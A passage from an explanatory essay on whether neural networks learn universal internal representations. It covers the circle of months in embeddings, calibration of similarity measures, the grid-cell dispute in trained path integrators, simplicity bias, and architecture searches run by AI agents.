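The faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so the first two coordinates dominate and trace a circle. The same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years, which don't repeat, and something like a map for the American states. These predictions closely matched word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models.

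Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while number words did not help.

This is good evidence that the circle doesn't depend on a transformer's backbone, since word2vec has no attention, residual stream or stack of layers. Karkada and colleagues suggest that "architecture-agnostic principles" largely govern such geometry. Their proof covers models that score pairs of words by inner products. Nearly all neural language models, including LSTMs, score possible next words in a similar way, so the result could extend to many architectures that nobody uses.

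This explanation may not extend to everything those architectures learn, because the theory deals only with pairs of words. For example, when the context makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months in a large language model becomes more regular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain why. The text also doesn't fully explain number features, since a plain LSTM learned the Fourier spikes already present in raw token frequencies but not the linearly separable remainders that a transformer learned from the same text. So the text can determine the rough shape of a representation in almost any model, but the finer structure also depends on the architecture.

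If training data alone explained the agreement, models with similar training data should be the most alike. In a test of a few language models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture family predicted similarity better than data source or training organization did. The paper doesn't treat this as decisive, since models with different architectures usually also differ in their data.

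### How much of the similarity is real?

Similarity scores can be high even for networks that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the models' width and depth.

Width affects a popular similarity measure called CKA (centered kernel alignment). For each model, CKA makes a table of inner products between the vectors for all pairs of inputs, then compares the two tables. If two models assign unrelated random vectors of length d to n inputs, their score is about d/(n + d) rather than zero. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 for vectors of length 256 and 0.8 for vectors of length 4,096. Wider models can therefore seem more alike just because they are wider. The nearest-neighbor score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

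Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs, and therefore more chances of a high score by luck. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and calculate the score again. They repeat this many times and set a threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a raw score s then becomes

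s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 gives a calibrated score of 0.2. When the raw score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the score computed after each shuffle is also the highest over all pairs, so the threshold accounts for the search.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, the CKA score correlated at 0.86 with how good the language model was. Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, while the nearest-neighbor score's correlation stayed near 0.85. As the language models improved, the paired models agreed more about which items are neighbors, but not about the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on local neighborhoods and not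 on a whole geometry. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a similar pattern in Pythia and Mamba.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even these neighborhoods are coarse. In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbors of a car may not be very similar to it, because the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million items, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, a car's nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

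This is a problem for the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that converge on one picture of reality should also agree about details. Richer captions helped, but there was little improvement beyond 100 to 250 words. Two language models do agree about details, but they typically have similar training text, objectives and architectures, any of which could explain the agreement.

Calibration also can't remove agreement that comes from a shared architecture. Shuffling estimates the score that unrelated representations would get, but two untrained networks that receive the same inputs are already related. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes a substantial part of the convergence to shared architecture. The untrained score alone doesn't establish that shared architecture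 is the cause, because training may erase the initial similarity, as it did to the neighborhoods in *To Align or Not To Align*, and create new similarity for other reasons.

Anyone who claims that representations are universal therefore has to specify how they measured similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share as the set of all tests on which they agree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures neighbor relations and distances separately, both locally and across the whole dataset. Neither approach alone would show whether the architecture, the data or the world caused the agreement.

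### Where constraints overlap

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet light but not red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to brains and artificial networks. They argue that systems agree to the extent that their inputs, goals, resources and architectures overlap, and that there is no single best representation for all of them to approach. They accept that some representations, such as one for solid obstacles, may be universal, but would attribute these to constraints that all systems happen to share.

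The two hypotheses differ most in how they explain disagreement. If all networks are approaching one optimum, the differences between them are errors and should vary haphazardly, whereas if each network adapts to its own constraints, the differences should be systematic. Bosch and colleagues cite a systematic difference between image classifiers, most of which rely on texture, and people, who rely more on shape. The contrast between attention layers and Mamba layers in Jamba2 is another example.

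This hypothesis can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, because one can always find a constraint that two systems share if they agree, or don't share if they disagree. It becomes testable only when someone specifies which constraint should matter for which property. Adding residual connections to an LSTM was a useful experiment of this kind.

The Umwelt hypothesis is compatible with selection. Bosch and colleagues point out that studies of universality have mostly used convolutional networks and transformers, with similar images of human surroundings. They suggest that the agreement could result from this narrow sampling. If engineers keep only architectures that run well on GPUs, those architectures share at least that constraint.

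### Brains as an outside case

Selection for fast training on GPUs can't explain what brains share with artificial networks, because brains never went through it. The clearest example is the edge detector, a unit that responds to edges of a particular orientation. Humans, mice and various computational models all have edge detectors, and a standard explanation is that they encode natural images efficiently when energy is limited. This account fits the data explanation and the Umwelt hypothesis well, and doesn't require a shared backbone.

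For more complex representations, researchers often fit a statistical model that predicts brain activity from a network's activations. Networks with very different architectures predict it about equally well. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites work by Hosseini and colleagues that links convergence among networks to how well they predict brain responses. One could conclude that the networks have all learned the same representations as the brain.

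Critics reply that the test is too easy. A fit with many adjustable weights can make quite different representations look alike. Bosch and colleagues warn that average scores across large areas of the brain can also hide differences. The networks rarely reach the noise ceiling, the highest score possible given the noise in the recordings. Some predict responses to natural scenes well but fail on synthetic images. Simon and colleagues accept that networks and brains have some similar representations but call the extent of the match controversial.

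*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a testable prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If models and brains are converging on the same representation of reality, larger, more competent and multimodal models should match brains better. Bosch and colleagues report that models that perform better do not necessarily match brains better, which is evidence against the simplest version of this prediction.

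Brains aren't entirely independent of engineered networks either. Many vision networks have a layered organization inspired by human vision, and they train on photographs people took, often with labels people chose. Animals also share ancestors, so Galton's problem applies to their brains too. Still, a property that appears in both a brain and a transformer probably doesn't depend on parts that only transformers have.

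### Predictions for architectures that nobody selected

These explanations can all be partly true, and the best one may differ between properties. For example, word co-occurrence explains the circle of months well, but it doesn't explain why residual connections helped an LSTM learn number features.

For any one property, the most informative experiment would use an architecture that few people have adopted. Researchers would train it on the same data as popular models until it reached the same loss, then look for the property. If it reliably lacked the property, neither a shared world nor shared data and objectives would be enough to explain why popular models have it. The losses must match because the Platonic hypothesis allows weak models to differ.

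Changing the training data would help separate the explanations further. One could train two popular models on texts with different statistics, such as ordinary text and text from a culture with a different calendar, and check whether they still agree. The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main cause of the agreement.

| Main cause of agreement | Neglected architecture, same data and loss | Neglected architecture, same data but higher loss | Popular architectures, data with different statistics |
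|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world | Agrees with popular models, if large and general enough | May differ in any way | Still agree, if both datasets describe the same world in enough detail |
| Shared data and objective | Agrees | Agrees on the simple statistics it has learned | Differ where the statistics differ |
| Measurement | High raw score, but near zero after calibration | Same | Same |
| Overlapping constraints | Differs where its design matters, as similar designs do | Differs systematically, not haphazardly | Differ systematically with the data |
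| Selection | Often lacks the shared property | Often lacks the shared property | Still agree, if the property comes from their common backbone |

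## What has been found by sampling architectures on purpose?

Most of the architectures in the last few sections were already popular when researchers looked inside them. To avoid selecting networks by popularity, researchers can define a space of possible networks, sample from it at random and count how many have the property. The space will still exclude some networks, but readers can see which ones. Only a few studies have sampled this way to study what networks represent internally, and the largest one covered here comes from neuroscience.

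### Comparing whole spaces

Radosavovic and colleagues set out the general method in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019). At the time, researchers usually compared two families of image classifiers by the best network found in each, which favors the family they searched more. Even if two families have the same distribution of error rates, the best of 1,000 networks from one will beat the best of 10 from the other about 99% of the time.

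Radosavovic and colleagues instead specify which settings can vary and over what range, draw n networks at random, train them all and compare the distributions of their errors:

F(e) = (number of networks with error below e) / n.

They also control for size, since one space may contain bigger networks than another. A follow-up, *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), sampled 500 networks from a space called AnyNetX. Plotting their errors against other network properties showed which parts of the space were worth keeping.

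The aim was to find better classifiers, but one could test each sampled network for property P instead of measuring its error. The sampling rule would provide the probability distribution needed for a claim about "most architectures". Random draws from the space also avoid Galton's problem, at least for claims about that space. If 500 draws all had P, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.6% of the space lacks it. This bound would not apply to networks outside the space, and the AnyNetX networks all have the same general structure.

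### Do networks that track position develop grid cells?

Some neurons in a rat's brain, called grid cells, fire whenever the animal stands at one of many points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists think the brain uses them for path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Place cells, in a neighboring region, typically fire at only one or a few locations.

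In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks develop grid-like representations. Cueva and Wei found square grids in recurrent networks, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate." The title of *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) is also a universality claim, though the abstract adds the condition "under a proper setting of training parameters."

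The most developed version is by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They got hexagonal grids from three quite different architectures: a one-layer feedforward network, an LSTM and a simple recurrent network. They also had a theory of why. Each network learned to output the activity of simulated place cells. Let P be the table of correct outputs, with a row for each location and a column for each place cell. The table

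Σ = PPᵀ

then gives the similarity of the correct outputs at every pair of locations. A network that reproduces P economically should represent the largest eigenvectors of Σ. As with the months of the year, these are waves if similarity depends only on distance. When activity can't be negative, the best solution combines three waves whose directions are 60° apart, and this makes a hexagonal grid.

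The shape of the simulated place cells determines which wavelengths dominate. A plain Gaussian bump favors the longest waves, so it gives no fine grid. A bump with an inhibitory ring around it can favor an intermediate wavelength:

p(d) = α_E e^(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I e^(−d²/2σ_I²),

where d is the distance from the cell's preferred location. Sorscher and colleagues gave their place cells such a ring.

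### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often networks trained only on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture (four recurrent types), activation function, optimizer, dropout, starting weights, seed and the form of the correct output. A network passed the position test if its average error was below 10 cm in a simulated arena 2.2 meters wide. It passed the grid test if at least one of its units looked enough like a grid cell.

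Most networks learned to track position, but few had any grid-like units. No such units appeared when the output was a pair of coordinates or a set of Gaussian bumps. They did appear when the output used a ringed bump called a difference of softmaxes, which earlier papers had used in their code but described as an ordinary difference of Gaussians. Schaeffer and colleagues also trained 1,086 networks on differences of Gaussians, within the range where the theory predicts grids. Only one matched the networks trained on differences of softmaxes, and two others with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

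Even with the special bump, modest changes in its width could make the grids disappear. They also disappeared when the simulated place cells varied in size and had several preferred locations each, as real ones do. The networks still tracked position just as well.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, that grid cells emerge "precisely when prior theory predicts they should". Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered, in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, that Sorscher and colleagues had tested bump widths only from 11 to 13 cm, while they themselves had tested 8 to 20 cm. They repeated their test with networks as large as those in the reply, and the grids were still sensitive to width. Sorscher and colleagues had also produced square grids from plain Gaussian bumps,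 using a more complicated network and randomly switching off half the units in one layer during training. These grids vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced this dropout or changed the optimizer, although the networks could still track position.

The two sides agree that path integration isn't enough and that the form of the output matters. Much of their disagreement is about which networks the claim covers. Sorscher and colleagues' theory covers networks with nonnegative activity and ringed place cells, but the highlights of their 2023 paper mention only path integration and nonnegative activity. The sweep refutes that broader claim. It also weakens the narrower one, since nearly all of the 1,086 networks failed where the theory predicted success.

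Schaeffer and colleagues think researchers who wanted to reproduce grid cells often tried different targets and penalties until they succeeded. If so, they selected networks for the property they then reported, rather than for anything to do with hardware. The three architectures that agreed had all been trained to produce the same kind of place cells, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

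We can't use the sweep to estimate what fraction of all path-integrating networks have grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately searched near settings that had worked before, and the fraction they found depends on how many networks they trained with each kind of output. The comparison between outputs is more informative, because the networks without grid cells had also learned to path-integrate.

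### Which conditions produce grid cells?

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and are less pessimistic about the models. They point out that sensitivity to settings does not rule the models out, because the brain could use settings that work. They consider it a more serious problem that nobody has observed place cells with the inhibitory ring.

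They also argue that path integration does contribute something. Without it, several models produce hexagonal cells in two orientations 30° apart, a pattern that experimenters have not seen in animals. Adding path integration lines them up. To separate the conditions, Dorrell and Whittington optimized a code for position directly, with few neurons and no negative activity:

| How the objective measures the code's quality | Without path integration | With path integration |
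|---|---|---|
| Linearly | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinearly | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

A module is a group of grid cells with the same spacing and orientation, and a rat has several. All four conditions produced place cells instead when there were more neurons than positions to encode.

This is a much better universality claim than "networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells", because it lists the conditions and includes cases where the property should be absent. But the table describes optimal codes, and training may produce other solutions. Dorrell and Whittington report that standard recurrent networks seem to track position using cells that fire in stripes, and can do so without their grid cells.

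In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), networks developed grid-like units with every seed. But one change to the model cut the number of grid cells from 58 to 3, and another left none that met the paper's standard criterion, while place cells still appeared. Changing only the seed would not have shown that the grid cells depended on these features of the model.

### Is a preference for simple functions universal?

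One of the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed for convergence is that deep networks prefer simple fits to their data. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested whether this preference belongs to networks in general. They gave small networks random weights and computed the output at every point on a grid of inputs. With two inputs, the result is a picture of the function. They then split the function into waves and calculated its average frequency,

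C = Σ_k k·a_k / Σ_k a_k,

where a_k is the strength of the waves with frequency k. A smooth function has a low C, and one that looks like static has a high C.

Networks with the popular ReLU activation almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation and depth, and layer normalization removed the effect of weight size. Gating increased complexity, while the number of units per layer had no effect. None of these networks had been trained, so neither data nor gradient descent can explain the results.

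Residual connections and normalization help deep networks train, which is a good reason for engineers to keep them, and they also favor simple functions. Filtering architectures for ease of training therefore plausibly also selects for a bias toward simple functions, which matters for universality. Teney and colleagues similarly argue that the conjecture that all nonlinear architectures generalize well ignores selection bias in the designs researchers have settled on.

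A defender could reply that every network that performs well may have this preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues built a network without it, whose weights directly set the strength of each wave. Gradient descent could train this network, but they call it practically useless.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, give evidence against this. They learned the activation function from data, building it from short line segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve results on held-out data. The outer loop kept restarting from new random weights so that the function couldn't adapt to one network.

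For image classification, an activation function that started as a ReLU ended up very close to GeLU, which is already popular. For tabular data and for predicting numerical values, quite different activations worked better, and the networks using them computed more complex functions. These results partly support the view that popular designs are optima, but only for the tasks that guided their development. Even for images, the optimum was not unique, because a search that started from a flat function found unusual, wave-like activations with about the same accuracy. Comparing the features inside networks with GeLU-like and wave-like activations would be a good test of universality, because the networks perform about equally well on the same data.

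### Transformers adapted to one task

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied the same idea to transformers. They replaced the activation function in the feed-forward blocks and changed how attention compares tokens. One can write the output of attention at position i as

Σ_j K(q_i, k_j) v_j / Σ_j K(q_i, k_j),

where q_i, k_j and v_j are vectors computed from the tokens. In a standard transformer, K is exp(q·k/√d), with d the length of the vectors. Here it became φ(q)·φ(k), with a learned function φ. After finding good functions for a task, the researchers froze them and trained new networks from scratch.

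On eight small tasks, such as addition, copying and recalling a value, the adapted transformers often learned faster, generalized better or varied less between seeds than the standard transformer. On two of the tasks, they needed a half to a third as many training steps. The team had first tuned the standard transformer's size, learning rate and other settings for each task, so extra tuning alone doesn't explain the gains. But most of the gains disappeared when the team used an architecture adapted to one task on another, and many of these combinations did worse than the standard transformer.

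The gains on English text and computer code were small but fairly consistent, and they carried over between datasets much better. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is not the only good design, or even a local optimum. They also say the new functions are not useful in practice, because the standard ones run more efficiently. A designer who cared only about loss would therefore choose slightly different functions from one who also cared about speed.

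Still, every network in this study is a transformer with two of its functions changed. The study measures performance, so it doesn't show whether the adapted networks have the same circuits. The recall task would be a natural place to look, since researchers already know how to find induction heads.

### Can starting weights make up for architecture?

A network's starting weights also influence what it learns, and nearly everyone draws them from similar random distributions. To test how much starting weights matter, researchers interested in human learning meta-trained 430 models, meaning they searched for starting weights that help a network learn a certain kind of problem. They used four architectures (simple feedforward networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers) and three tasks.

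Good starting weights greatly reduced the differences in performance between architectures, and sometimes eliminated them. Where differences remained, architectures that did well with ordinary starting weights tended to benefit more from meta-training. All the architectures generalized poorly to problems far from those used in meta-training.

This makes failures harder to interpret, because an LSTM that lacks a feature transformers have might have gained it with different starting weights. The result doesn't show that the architectures became alike inside, but it does extend the possible reference class, because a claim about an architecture could cover every starting point or only the random ones people normally use.

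### Searches run by AI agents

AI agents can now propose, train and compare architectures on their own, so they could in principle produce the varied sample that human researchers haven't. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures they consider state of the art. The best one improved on DeltaNet nearly three times as much as Mamba-2 does. But all the experiments were on linear attention, a family of token mixers that includes DeltaNet, so the 105 architectures are closely related.

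*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes an even more local search. An agent changed one thing in a transformer, trained it for five minutes, and kept the change only if the result improved. It repeated this about 100 times per run. This kind of search can't easily reach a very different design if the designs in between perform worse.

The study also included a random search, which comes closer to a proper sample. It varied depth, width, number of attention heads, activation function and whether attention covered the whole sequence or a window. These settings allow at most 4,368 combinations, all of them transformers. In another comparison, the agent could tune the training settings but not change the architecture, which shows how much improvement comes from tuning alone.

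In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a complete network and then divides it into slots with interchangeable parts. A conventional search then tries combinations of the parts. The language model's own proposals improved quickly, then leveled off, and the conventional search found further gains. The slots define a clear space of architectures, which a universality study needs. But the language model chooses that space, and it presumably learned about architectures from a literature full of transformers.

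These searches mostly add detail about kinds of architecture that people had already explored, because the searches' designers asked for better performance. This isn't necessarily a limit on what agents can do. Someone could instead ask an agent for networks without a residual stream or normalization, and have it put as much effort into tuning them as engineers put into tuning transformers.

### What a good sample needs

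A sample of architectures needs a stated space and a rule for drawing from it. It is better to report results for each part of the space than a single overall percentage, because the overall percentage depends on how much of the sample comes from each part. For example, suppose half of the networks with one kind of output develop a feature and no other networks do. The overall share is 10% if a fifth of the sampled networks have that output and 40% if four-fifths do.

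The sample should include failures, but researchers have to distinguish networks that never learned the task from those that learned it without developing the property. Only the second kind counts against a claim about successful networks. Schaeffer and colleagues could make this distinction because they measured position error and grid cells separately. The distinction is harder to make for the plain LSTM that lacked number features, since it may have been a poor language model.

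Every design also needs a comparable amount of tuning, ideally the same number of trials over a range of settings wide enough to suit all of them. Using the same learning rate for every design is not enough, because Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba and Hyena work well only within narrow ranges of learning rates.

Finally, researchers need comparisons in which only one component changes, as when Fu and colleagues added residual connections to an LSTM. But results from a single starting design can be misleading, because the effect of one component can depend on the others. In the random networks that Teney and colleagues studied, for example, depth made functions more complex with tanh but not with ReLU. Training every combination of a few components would be safer.

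For example, one could vary the token mixer (attention or an LSTM), residual connections, normalization, feed-forward blocks and gating. Two options for each would give 32 designs, and for each component, 16 pairs of designs would differ only in that component. Training every design at ten learning rates, with three seeds per rate, would take 960 runs. That is less than a tenth of the number in the grid-cell study, though each language model would take more compute to train.
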